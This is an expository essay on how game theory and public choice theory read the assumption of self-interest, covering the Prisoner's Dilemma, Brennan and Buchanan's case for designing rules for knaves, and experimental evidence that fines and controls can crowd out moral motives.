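# Self-interest assumptions in game theory: strong egoism, behaviourally informed egoism and their predictions for AI developers and AI agents

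## What it means to assume that agents are self-interested

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Public choice, the branch of economics that applies market models to voters, politicians and officials, draws on it heavily. To predict anything, modellers in either field must first assume what the participants want, and they usually assume that each wants as much as possible for itself. This assumption can mean several things, and predictions about who keeps or breaks an agreement depend on which meaning the modeller chooses. This is true whether the participants are neighbours sharing a pasture, companies developing AI, or AI agents (AI systems that choose actions towards a goal, often on someone's behalf).

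### Two games

The best-known model in game theory is the Prisoner's Dilemma. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with Tanya and Cinque in separate cells after a bank robbery, where a prosecutor invites each to confess. In the usual telling, if only one prisoner confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a fairly long sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a short one.

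Without the story, four payoffs remain. T (temptation) goes to a player who defects on a cooperator, R (reward) to each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) to each when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) to a player who cooperates with a defector. Any game with T above R, R above P and P above S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let the values be 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

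| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 dollars by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting pays better either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best for a player whatever the others do. Column can reason in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1 dollar when each could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switched to cooperating while the other still defected would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defecting and rise from 2 to 3.

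With these numbers, cooperating always costs the cooperator 1 dollar and gives the other player 2. The public goods game has the same structure with more people. Suppose four players have 10 dollars each and choose how much to pay into a pool, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among them. Each dollar paid in returns 50 cents to every player, including the payer, so a player who wants only money keeps everything. Each player ends with 10 dollars if all four do this, and with 20 if all four pay in everything. If one player keeps the 10 dollars while the other three pay in theirs, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. Economists call both games social dilemmas because each player gains by defecting, yet all are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

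### Payoff and utility

Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but people disagree about what the numbers represent. Dollars are a material payoff, meaning what a player receives in money, points or other goods, before counting any concern for others. Utility is a number that represents everything the player cares about in an outcome, which may include what happens to other people. Getting from "defecting brings in more dollars" to "the player will defect" requires the further premise that the player cares only about those dollars. The story of Tanya and Cinque explicitly includes that premise, since both care much more about their own freedom than about each other's welfare.

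Drop the premise and the game can change. The next table keeps the dollars fixed and varies how much Row cares about Column.

| Outcome | Dollars (Row, Column) | Row's utility, caring only about Row's dollars | Row's utility, counting Column's dollars at a quarter | Row's utility, counting Column's dollars in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
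| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0, 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

In the last column, cooperation is the dominant strategy: it gives 4 against 3 if Column cooperates and 3 against 2 if Column defects. A player with those concerns is therefore not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the dollar payoffs are the same. A player who gives Column's dollars a quarter of the weight of their own is still in one, because the ranking of the four outcomes has not changed. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* works through a similar case with two partial altruists, each of whom wants both money and the other's satisfaction. A slight change in how they weight the two aims can determine whether the dilemma remains. Whether kindness removes the dilemma thus depends on its strength, and exact formulas for social preferences (preferences over other people's payoffs or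 intentions) can specify how much is enough.

Many theorists write utilities into the table from the start, instead of dollars. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, treats the numbers as rankings only, so replacing a 4 with 12,468 would not change the game. The rankings stand for what Hausman calls "total subjective comparative evaluations", which already reflect everything that matters to the player, including affection, guilt and a sense of duty. The table also ranks outcomes that differ only in what the *other* player does. A player never chooses between those outcomes, so an observer cannot simply infer the rankings from behaviour, contrary to what some economists hold.

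On Hausman's usage, the payoffs in a table already reflect any concern the players have for each other. If the table still reads 3, 2, 1, 0, that concern, if any, was too weak to change the order, so the possibility that the players are nice is no objection. The players need not be selfish either. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the dilemma can arise for people pursuing any goals at all. For example, two charities, each devoted to its own cause, can face one even if nobody on either staff is selfish.

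The sentence "people often cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma" is therefore ambiguous. It is an ordinary factual claim if the payoffs are dollars, but if they are utilities, it is the much stranger claim that people often choose what they themselves rank lower, all things considered.

### Three readings of self-interest

On the weakest reading, a self-interested agent maximises some utility function, whatever it contains. *The Weak Rationality Principle in Economics* (Kirchgaessner, 2005) leaves the contents open and requires only that a person's preferences be consistent at the moment of choice. The person acts on their own preferences, which may be benevolent or malicious. *Mutual support in games* gives the example of a married couple who each pick the other's favourite music. Both spouses maximise their own utility without being selfish.

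The weakness of this reading is that it applies to almost anything. Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, observes that economists have extended it to rats, bears and bacteria, and that it would fit robots equally well. If somebody prefers an option worth 4 dollars to one worth 5, the theorist can always suppose that the first has some other attraction, such as the pleasure of seeing another person win. Since nobody can observe utility directly, no choice could refute the claim. Philosophers met the same problem in psychological egoism, the doctrine that each person ultimately aims only at their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with a soldier who pushes someone else onto it. If self-interest means doing what one most wants, the two are equally selfish, and the term no longer draws the distinction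 people use it for.

Strong egoism makes the much bolder claim that an agent cares only about its own material payoff and will break promises or rules whenever doing so increases that payoff. Its utilities in the 3-2-1-0 game are the dollar amounts, so it defects in a single round, even after promising not to. The claim has the merit of being testable. It is also stronger than most versions of psychological egoism, which hold that agents pursue their own welfare, because welfare might include being loved or respected as well as having money.

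Behaviourally informed egoism lies between the two. It assumes that agents are strongly influenced by self-interest, but also by empirically measured social preferences, norms and limits of reasoning, to degrees that differ between agents. The 3-2-1-0 table alone is therefore not enough to predict what they will do. One also has to know who is playing and, for some players, what they expect of each other.

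"Strong egoism" and "behaviourally informed egoism" are descriptions rather than established terms in the literature. The nearest established term for a strong egoist is "rational egoist". *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) places rational egoists in the same models as "conditional cooperators" (people who prefer to cooperate if they expect enough others to do so) and "willing punishers". *Homo economicus*, the "economic man" of the textbooks, is also close, but he is usually assumed to have great powers of calculation as well as being selfish. Brennan and Buchanan defended him as a cautious assumption for designing constitutions rather than as a description of real people. The closest term for behaviourally informed egoism is "bounded self-interest", from *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* (Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler, 1998).

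### How critics and defenders talk past each other

A 1999 exchange in *Business Ethics Quarterly* went wrong in this way. Solomon (1999), in *Game Theory As A Model For Business And Business Ethics*, called the theory "dangerous and demeaning" and charged that it either misdescribes human behaviour or implicitly recommends behaving badly. Binmore (1999), in *Game Theory and Business Ethics*, replied that no game theorist he knew practised what Solomon was attacking. Solomon was criticising strong egoism and Binmore was defending the formal reading, so each could be right about the version he had in mind. Mathiesen (1999), in *Game Theory in Business Ethics*, asked the better question of why critics keep making the same mistake, if it is one. She partly blames the teachers, because students first meet the theory through two criminals deciding whether to betray each other. Applied work also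 often makes substantial assumptions about motive, even though the mathematics requires none.

Even the nickname "Max U" has more than one meaning. *Elinor Ostrom on choice, collective action and rationality* (Lewis and Petersen, 2023) cites the economist Deirdre McCloskey's description of Max U as a narcissistic sociopath who obeys the rules of the game, "Or not, if he can get away with it", which describes the strong egoist. Hodgson uses the name for the bare assumption of utility maximisation, which implies nothing about the agent's character.

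Hodgson's argument seems to go wrong when he objects that a utility maximiser who helps others is still "serving his own selfishness". He has already shown that a utility function can fit any behaviour. If utility only records what someone ranks higher, then "she helped because it gave her more utility" just means "she preferred to help", which doesn't make her selfish. The objection is stronger against models in which people help for the sake of a "warm glow", a private pleasure in giving, because the helper then benefits from helping.

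Defenders slip in the opposite direction, and I think more often in ways that affect predictions.

Some writers start from the claim that everybody maximises utility, which is safe because any behaviour can be made to fit it, and conclude that a firm or an official will cheat. That prediction follows only from strong egoism. When somebody points to honest or generous conduct, these writers fall back on the claim about utility. Hodgson quotes two management scholars for whom "self-interest, rightly understood" is compatible with trust, community-building and any other virtue, but assuming self-interest in that sense gives no reason to expect betrayal.

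### Sen, Kavka and Pettit on weaker self-interest

Many positions are possible between the formal reading and strong egoism. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen explored them by dividing the standard assumption into three parts, which Lewis and Petersen set out. Self-centred welfare means that a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption. Self-welfare goal means that the person's only goal is to maximise that welfare. Self-goal choice means that the person's own goals guide every choice, unconstrained by rules of conduct or other people's goals.

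One can drop any of these assumptions and keep the others. A parent who suffers when a child suffers violates the first, but may still pursue only their own welfare. Someone who works for a cause that will succeed only after their death violates the second. Sen explained the third by contrasting sympathy with commitment in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" (reproduced in part in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). Your concern about torture is sympathy if hearing about it makes you sick, and commitment if it leaves you feeling no worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to act against it. Commitment therefore "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

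Sympathy leads to cooperation by changing the players' utilities, as in the table above. A committed player may still prefer 3 dollars to 2 but cooperate anyway, because members of the group follow certain rules and ask what "we" should do. Sen suggests that such players act as if they ranked mutual cooperation above exploiting a partner. This turns the situation into an assurance game, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. When both cooperate, each gets 2 dollars instead of 1, which is a better result even by the goals they set aside.

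Not everyone accepts that commitment is a separate motive. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, agrees with the economists who hold that all action depends on the agent's own desires, so that someone who keeps a promise must at least want to keep it. Kirchgaessner thinks commitment can technically be written into a utility function, and that the only open question is whether doing so is appropriate. Both sides can describe the same cooperative move in a single round of the game, so the disagreement matters only for what would change that move. If cooperation became worth less to the partner, a sympathetic player would have less reason to cooperate, while a player who is keeping a rule would have as much reason as before.

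The philosopher Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism" holds that people mostly, but not always, act to promote their own interests. As Seven Pillars Institute's *Predominant Egoism* summarises it, self-interest tends to override other motives until people have reached a desirable level of security and welfare. Even then, they make only limited serious sacrifices, mainly for family, close friends or projects they feel attached to. The *Egoism* entry adds that unselfish acts typically require little sacrifice and bring others a large gain.

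Kavka's version can treat the soldier on the grenade as an exception, so it doesn't have to redefine his motive. It also fits better with the psychologist Daniel Batson's experiments, which the same entry describes. Batson tested whether people who feel strong empathy help only to relieve their own distress or to escape blame. Neither an easy way to escape the distress nor the belief that their behaviour would stay secret reduced their helping. These results are strong evidence against the claim that nobody ever ultimately aims at another's good, but not against the claim that people are mostly self-interested. However, Kavka's version is vaguer. In the 3-2-1-0 game, where cooperating costs 1 dollar and gives the partner 2, it suggests that friends will cooperate more than strangers, and that people will cooperate less as the stakes rise to thousands of dollars. Kavka gives no figure for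 where the change comes.

Pettit's proposal concerns *when* self-interest operates. Economists explain conduct by self-regarding desires, yet outside markets, people seem to think in terms of friendship, fairness and what others expect of them. They give a friend routine help when asked, for example, or call back when someone leaves a message. Gary Becker answered that people need not be conscious of maximising anything, but Pettit finds the idea that everyone is unconsciously selfish about as believable as classical Freudianism. He suggests instead that people let such considerations guide them, on a "cultural pilot", until a decision threatens their own interests badly enough to alarm them. They then consider their own advantage and generally act on it. The threshold for alarm differs from person to person.

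On this account, self-interest is a standby cause. Pettit compares it to posts along the path of a ball that is rolling straight. The posts do not touch the ball, so they do not explain why it started or why it keeps going, but they do explain why it would return to its line if something knocked it off course. Similarly, he argues, American slave-holders justified slavery in more or less religious terms, but economic interest can still explain why it withstood every challenge from emancipationists until the Civil War.

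The account depends on people heeding the alarm, and Pettit says that whether they do is a wholly empirical question. His evidence that they do is two thousand years of received opinion, including Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, whose wearer can turn invisible and do wrong unpunished. This evidence is suggestive but includes no measurements. If he is right, people's behaviour when stakes are low is a poor guide to their behaviour when stakes are high. Two colleagues might cooperate over a few dollars for years without a selfish thought, and an observer would learn little from this about what either would do with a career at risk.

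### Selfishness and rationality are separate assumptions

The assumptions so far concern what agents want, which is separate from how well they pursue it. Pettit distinguishes "content-centred" assumptions, about what people desire, from "process-centred" ones, about how desires lead to action. Jolls and colleagues list bounded self-interest, bounded rationality and bounded willpower as three distinct departures from the standard model. In the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, people have limited information and ability to calculate, so they search only until an option looks good enough. A purely greedy person can choose this way, and someone who calculates flawlessly can be devoted to other people.

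Kirchgaessner blames much confusion in the literature on mixing up self-interest and rationality, and he uses voting as an example. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a purely self-interested, rational voter should stay at home, as Anthony Downs argued in 1957. Yet millions of people vote. Some critics have counted this as a failure of rational choice theory, but Kirchgaessner replies that it refutes the self-interest assumption, not the rationality assumption, because someone who thinks voting is a duty acts rationally by going to the polls. Since 1968, political scientists have built models that include such a moral motive. Kirchgaessner says something similar about Sen's "rational fool", who is a fool because of what he wants, not because he reasons well about how to get it.

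Even Ostrom, whose work on shared pastures, forests and fisheries did much to discredit the simple egoist model, is hard to classify. She wanted a theory of "boundedly rational and moral behaviour", which relaxes the assumptions of both full rationality and self-interest. Lewis and Petersen conclude that she broke with the standard model mainly over rationality, because she thought the problems people face are too complex for them to maximise anything. On their reading, she did not share Sen's view that people may set their own goals aside.

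The difference matters in practice in the public goods game. Suppose one player pays 10 dollars into the pool because she has misunderstood the rules and thinks it will make her richer, and another pays 10 dollars because he wants the other three players to have the money. The organiser can't tell these contributions apart from the amounts alone. If the organiser explains the arithmetic again, the first player has every reason to stop contributing, while the second has learned nothing relevant to his choice.

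## Why public choice assumes selfish officials, and what that can cost

Public choice began as a criticism of how economists treated government. They would find a market failure, such as pollution that costs the polluter nothing, and expect the state to fix it, imagining the state as united, competent and benevolent. Econlib's introduction to public choice calls this a lazy habit, because economists don't ask why the people who make up the state would do what they recommend. Public choice theorists divide "the government" into legislators, committee chairs, agency staff and voters, and ask what each of them knows and stands to gain.

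Tariffs show how the method works. A small industry may gain a great deal from a tariff, while the cost falls on millions of consumers who each lose too little to organise against it. The industry's lobbyists and the legislators deal with each other year after year, so they can strike bargains and punish anyone who backs out. Ordinary self-interest is enough for the tariff to pass, even though it leaves the public worse off.

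They do have to be fairly self-interested, though. Gordon Tullock, who helped found the field, wrote that it assumes voters, politicians and bureaucrats to be "mainly self-interested". Formal models often treat them as entirely self-interested. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan did this in books of 1980 and 1981 on the government's powers to tax and to issue money, where they gave politicians the motives that economists usually give to firms. One reviewer found "fascist" overtones in such a cynical view of people. Brennan and Buchanan (1985) answered such critics in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*, by defending *Homo economicus* as a tool for choosing between sets of rules.

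### The same motives in markets and in politics

Brennan and Buchanan's first argument is that a fair comparison of institutions must assume the same motives in each. Suppose an economist compares a private bus company with a city-run one, and assumes that the company's manager wants money while the city's manager wants to serve passengers. The city service will look better, but the economist learns nothing about public ownership, because the assumed motives differ as well as the rules. If a person in a market uses whatever power they have to become richer, the economist should assume that the same person would do so in office, and attribute any difference in conduct to the rules.

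The rules can often explain the difference. A shopper who compares two cars gets the car they choose, but a voter who compares two tariff policies almost never decides which one the country adopts. The same person may therefore spend weeks studying the cars and no time on the tariffs, even if they are equally selfish and intelligent in both roles.

This is a good argument against the benevolent state, but it gives no particular support to strong egoism. Brennan and Buchanan concede that symmetry requires only that economists apply the same model everywhere. Assuming mixed motives in both markets and politics would satisfy it equally well, and this is how Econlib's introduction presents it. Entrepreneurs may care about their community, and officials may have real public purposes. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had already written that members of parliament are "precisely as interested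 in the general welfare as are their constituents".

Assuming symmetry also rules out the possibility that people want different things in different institutions, so that someone who chases profit at work takes on the role of a statesman in office. Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge a literature on such roles but decline to discuss it. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that rules change preferences as well as incentives, and later critics have tried to meet it.

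### Drafting a contract as if for a rogue

The analogy with contracts comes closer to justifying selfishness in particular. A wants a house and must pay B, a builder, a large sum in advance. A first asks about B's reputation, and would not hire B if fraud seemed likely. Once they agree, A still hires a lawyer, who drafts the contract as if B would cheat at any opportunity. Neither A nor the lawyer needs to believe this. They assume it because the contract is there in case B turns out to be dishonest, and an honest B would have built the house without one.

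Brennan and Buchanan think the same of constitutions. They argue that we cannot test whether a set of rules turns conflict into cooperation by assuming that everybody is already cooperative, since there would then be no conflict to resolve. They use Adam Smith's butcher as an example. The butcher may well feel kindly towards his customers, but a market supplies them with meat even if he doesn't, and the economist wants to test for this property.

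Whether to have a contract at all is a separate question, which Brennan and Buchanan say depends on what the contract costs. They add that constitutional design matters less if people care about others in all but minor ways. They count the lawyer's fee as a cost, but not the possibility that B will feel insulted by forty clauses about fraud and build a worse house.

### Why the average official is the wrong model

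Brennan and Buchanan also argue against designing rules for an official of typical selfishness, which someone who accepts the contract analogy might still prefer. Doing so would underestimate the harm, they argue, because each further worsening of behaviour does more harm than the last.

Their example is monopoly. A monopolist who maximises profit produces less than competing firms would and charges more. Society loses the value of the missing units, less what they would have cost to make. Buyers value the first missing units at barely more than their cost, but they value each further unit more. With a straight-line demand curve, half the shortfall in output therefore causes only a quarter of the loss. If half of all monopolists maximise profit and the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit, the best single forecast of the price is halfway between the two. But if the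 full monopoly loss is 100 dollars, the loss at the halfway price is 25 dollars, while the average loss across the two kinds of firm is 50 dollars.

The same calculation works for officials. In a simple example, selfishness runs from 0 to 1, the harm an official does is the square of their selfishness, and half the officials are at 0 and half at 1.

| How the designer models officials | Selfishness | Average harm |
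|---|---|---|
| As the mix they really are | half at 0, half at 1 | 0.5 |
| As all equal to the average official | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| As all equal to the official who does the true average harm | about 0.71 | 0.5 |
| As all fully selfish | 1 | 1 |

A designer who plans for the average official expects half the harm that will occur. To predict the harm correctly using a single type of official, the designer has to assume a selfishness of the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. This official is more selfish than average, as Brennan and Buchanan claim, but is not a strong egoist. A designer who assumes that every official is fully selfish expects twice the true harm, and so would pay up to twice what a perfect safeguard is worth.

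How far to lean towards the worst case depends on how selfishness varies among officials. If one official in ten is fully selfish (1) and the rest are not selfish at all (0), average selfishness and average harm are both 0.1. An official who does that average amount of harm has a selfishness of about 0.32, which is three times the average but still closer to 0 than to 1. If all officials were equally selfish, or if harm rose in a straight line with selfishness, there would be no reason to assume more selfishness than the average.

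Brennan and Buchanan are inconsistent about how much they have shown. They say in one place that the right model lies "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole" than the average does, which the arithmetic supports. Elsewhere they conclude that the textbook profit-maximiser, or something near it, may be justified, but that requires further facts about the mix. The difference matters in practice because strict rules also stop people from doing good. Their example is the balanced-budget amendment that Americans debated in the early 1980s. It would have kept politicians from borrowing to win votes, but it might also have kept far-sighted ones from steadying the economy in a recession. They admit that assuming *Homo economicus* pushes such decisions towards less discretion.

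The convexity argument (economists call a curve that steepens in this way convex) is a reason to pay attention to variation among officials. A designer who knows that half the officials are at 0 and half at 1 can average the harm directly and doesn't need a single representative official. Brennan and Buchanan also argue that a few selfish people can lead others to act selfishly in self-defence, and that power attracts those who most want to use it. Both of these arguments also depend on the mix of types.

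### A fiction for design, not a forecast

None of this commits Brennan and Buchanan to the view that officials really are selfish. They call *Homo economicus* a "useful fiction", and a caricature that is appropriate "not because it is empirically valid but because it is analytically germane". They concede that economists who use it to predict behaviour struggle to explain why people vote in large electorates, volunteer to defend their country or pay income tax voluntarily. They also consider the empirical case for it weaker than some of their "more zealous colleagues" do. They say the only facts they need about people are that people buy less of something when its price rises and that people regard their own interests as different from those of others.

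An economist predicting what monopolists will charge should use whatever mixture of private and public motives best fits the record, but one choosing between rules should assume that people are more selfish than the record suggests. On this account, an economist who reads *The Reason of Rules* and then predicts that a particular minister will take a bribe has misused the book, just as A would be wrong to call B a crook because the contract guards against fraud.

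The opposite mistake is also easy to make. High voter turnout refutes strong egoism as a forecast of how voters behave, but it does not show that a constitution should rely on their public spirit, just as a builder's honest record is no reason to skip the contract.

### Hume's knaves

Brennan and Buchanan say that they took this procedure from the classical political economists, and quote the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume endorsed a maxim of political writers that, in the design of a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" with no aim but private interest. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the phrase. Hume goes on, in a passage quoted less often, to find it strange that a maxim "should be true in politics, which is false in fact".

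Hume's explanation differs from the convexity argument. He thinks people are more honest in private than in public life because honour restrains them when they act alone. A party member knows the party will approve of whatever serves it, and soon learns to despise opponents' complaints. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most members, the whole body acts as if none of them cared about the public. On this account, politicians have the same nature as other people, but they behave worse in public life because it changes whose good opinion they can lose.

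The remedy Hume describes is patronage rather than wise restrictions. The House of Commons of his day could have stripped the Crown of all its powers by withholding money. According to Hume, it held back because the Crown had offices to give away and enough members wanted one. He was willing to let critics call this corruption, and thought some degree of it necessary to the constitution.

Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, use this passage against Buchanan. They argue that Hume relies on knaves at every level, since the greed of individual members restrains the greed of the House. Buchanan wants constitutional rules to restrain politicians, but somebody has to write and enforce those rules. If everyone is a knave, whoever writes the constitution will write it to suit themselves. In their view, Buchanan must therefore assume that public-spirited people do this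 work, and so he gives up the symmetry between markets and politics where he needs it most. The criticism is strongest against anyone who treats universal selfishness as a fact. A designer who uses it as a fiction can admit that public spirit exists and try to rely on it as little as possible, but will still need some.

### When rules change motives

So far, the types have stayed the same under any rule, so the half at 0 remain at 0 whether the constitution is lenient or strict. The main objection to designing for knaves is that the rule may change people's types. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey stated this objection in the title of a 1997 paper, *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*. Economists use "crowding out" to mean that an outside incentive or control weakens a person's own reasons for doing something.

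Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, argued that economists who design incentives can accept that people have morals, but must assume that an incentive such as a fine adds a reason to behave well without changing the reasons people already have. He calls this assumption separability. Suppose conscience alone would lead a resident to recycle six bottles out of ten, and a fine alone would lead a resident with no conscience to recycle three. If separability holds, the fine brings the conscientious resident to nine. If it fails, the resident may decide that paying the fine settles the matter, and recycle four.

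The same possibility changes the calculation about officials. In the mix of half at 0 and half at 1, average harm is 0.5. If a rule prevents 20 per cent of the harm any official would otherwise do, and motives stay the same, average harm falls to 0.4. But if the rule offends the public-spirited half and moves them from 0 to 0.6, each of them does harm of about 0.29, each of the selfish half does 0.8, and the average rises to about 0.54, which is higher than with no rule. A move from 0 to 0.5 would leave the average unchanged. A rule that prevents at least half of all harm cannot increase average harm in this example, even if it makes everybody fully selfish. Crowding out is therefore a danger mainly for weak rules. The size of the danger depends on how far real people's motives shift, which has to be established by evidence.

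### The day-care fines

The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents were late. After four weeks of counting late pick-ups, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels per child for delays of ten minutes or more. This was under 3 dollars, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. The centres added the fines to parents' monthly bills, and stopped fining parents without explanation at the start of week 17.

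| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that imposed the fine, and it stayed high after they withdrew it. Bowles and many others think the fine crowded out parents' sense of obligation not to impose on the teachers, by turning lateness into something they could buy.

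However, Gneezy and Rustichini point out that purely selfish parents could have produced the same figures. The contract gave the closing time but not the consequences of missing it, so a parent might have feared that an annoyed owner would eventually expel the child. In their game, some owners are severe and can expel, while others are mild and can only charge a fine. Parents cannot tell which kind they face, so they keep their lateness low. An owner who announces a small fine reveals that she is mild. Parents who value an extra half-hour at more than 10 shekels can then come late as often as they like, and cancelling the fine does not restore their fear of expulsion. The game predicts few late parents at first, more during the fine and no improvement afterwards. It also fits the gradual rise over the first few weeks of the fine, when parents may have been testing whether anything worse would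 follow.

The moral explanation fits the results less well. If parents first thought, "The teacher is being kind, so I should not take advantage", and the fine led them to think, "This is a service with a price", lateness should rise during the fine and fall once it is removed. Lateness did not fall, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They conclude that their data cannot refute either account. The study is therefore good evidence that a small penalty can backfire, but poor evidence that it does so by eroding morals.

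Another of their experiments is harder to explain with strong egoism. They paid students 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. One group heard nothing more about money, and other groups received 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The students on 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including the one that earned nothing extra. A student who cared only about money would have made no effort without extra pay and at least a little for 0.1 shekels. There was also no owner whose severity the tiny payment could reveal.

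### Control in the laboratory and the forest

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the builder's contract more directly in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one of the 41 experiments that Bowles reviews. An "agent", in a role like an employee's, received 120 points and decided how many to give up for a "principal". The principal gained two points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the agent free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment. A strong egoist gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expects strong egoists should always impose the minimum.

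Principals who set a minimum often received less as a result. When the minimum was 5, agents gave about 12 points on average if it was imposed and about 25 if it was not. When it was 10, they gave about 17.5 and 23. The loss shrank because a higher minimum forced more out of agents who would otherwise have given nothing. Bowles relates the result to "control aversion", the dislike of having somebody else take over a decision that one was ready to make well.

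Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the study in 2012 and found a smaller effect. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat *The Hidden Costs of Control* and records the outcome as mixed. Some agents did give less when controlled, but this loss usually did not outweigh what the minimum gained from the others. The result weakens the claim that control backfires overall, but does not refute the claim that it leads some agents to give less, which strong egoism cannot predict.

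Juan Camilo Cardenas and colleagues studied a similar question in rural Colombia by asking people who live off local forests to play a game about using a forest. Each player privately chose how much to take from a shared stock, and each earned the most by taking more than was best for the group. For eight rounds, with no talking and no rules, players took an amount roughly midway between the selfish level and the group's best level. The researchers then let some groups talk face to face, though not make binding promises, and these groups took less. Other groups could not talk but were given a limit, enforced by inspections and a fine too small to make obeying it the most profitable choice. At first these groups kept close to the limit. By the last three rounds they were taking almost exactly what a selfish player would, and giving up only a fifth as much income for the forest as the groups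 that talked.

Bowles infers that the fine "all but extinguished" the players' ethical motives. The inference is reasonable but needs care, because he measures restraint as the gap between how much players took from the forest and how much would have earned them the most. The fine lowered the most profitable amount, so players could show less restraint without taking more.

Bowles finds that separability commonly fails across the 41 experiments. Incentives strengthened moral motives in a few cases but more often weakened them. This weakening can also outlast the incentive. In a public goods experiment by Josef Falkinger and colleagues, a scheme of rewards and penalties greatly raised contributions while it operated. When the subjects later played without it, they contributed 26 per cent less than people who had never experienced it.

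### What decides whether motives weaken or strengthen

In a survey of laboratory and field studies, Frey and Reto Jegen found compelling evidence that incentives can strengthen motives (crowding in) as well as weaken them (crowding out). Frey's explanation is that people respond to what an intervention implies about them. In *Trusting Constitutions*, Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) argue that rules weaken motives when people see them as controlling, or as a failure to acknowledge that they were already behaving well. Rules that people see as supportive strengthen motives, and people are more likely to see rules that way if they had a say in making them.

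Haifa can be compared with the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found that late pick-ups fell by nearly 40 per cent, from about 159 a month to 96. They credit three differences from the Israeli scheme. The town consulted parents and staff first, justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by its cost, and scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, with expulsion of the child as a last resort.

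The result fits Frey's theory, since parents had helped design the scheme and heard a moral reason for it. It fits the selfish explanation of Haifa equally well, because parents who know the town can expel their child have no reason to think a fine is the worst that can happen. The town introduced all these features together and had no comparison group, so its results cannot show which of them worked. They do show that fining late parents does not always backfire.

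The strength of enforcement also matters. Bohnet and Frey, with Steffen Huck, modelled people deciding whether to honour a contract and tested the model in a laboratory. People honoured the contract when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was in between. Weak enforcement made people more trustworthy, while medium enforcement made them less so. Trustworthiness mattered less under strong enforcement, because even a selfish person had little to gain from breaking the contract. Similarly, in the calculation about officials, a rule that prevented a fifth of the harm could backfire, but one that prevented half could not.

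The evidence on whole constitutions is thinner. Frey and colleagues compare Swiss cantons. They class about a third as direct democracies, where citizens can call referendums and propose laws, and another third as cantons that leave most decisions to elected representatives. Using data from 1965, 1970 and 1978, they estimate how much income taxpayers hid, allowing for tax rates, audits, fines and income. The share of income hidden was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons in the direct democracies, or about 1,600 francs less per taxpayer, and about 4 points above the average in the representative cantons. The frequency of audits and the size of fines had no statistically significant effect.

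These figures are consistent with the theory that people who help make the rules are more willing to follow them, but they don't prove it, because cantons were not assigned their constitutions at random. People who already trusted their neighbours may have been more likely both to keep direct democracy and to pay their taxes. Frey and colleagues' comparison between countries has a similar problem. They observe that tax evasion is low in Switzerland and the United States, which mostly accept a taxpayer's own declaration, and higher in Germany, France and Italy, which they describe as more distrustful. Governments may have become distrustful because their citizens were already evading tax.

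### How public choice can answer

Brennan and Buchanan cannot dismiss this evidence on principle, because they asked for proof that institutions change motives as well as prices, and the experiments provide some. They also remark that observed behaviour depends partly on existing institutions, so new rules may change behaviour in ways that nobody can yet observe. This is a reason to distrust forecasts based on present conduct, but it is an equally strong reason not to assume that motives will stay the same under a new rule.

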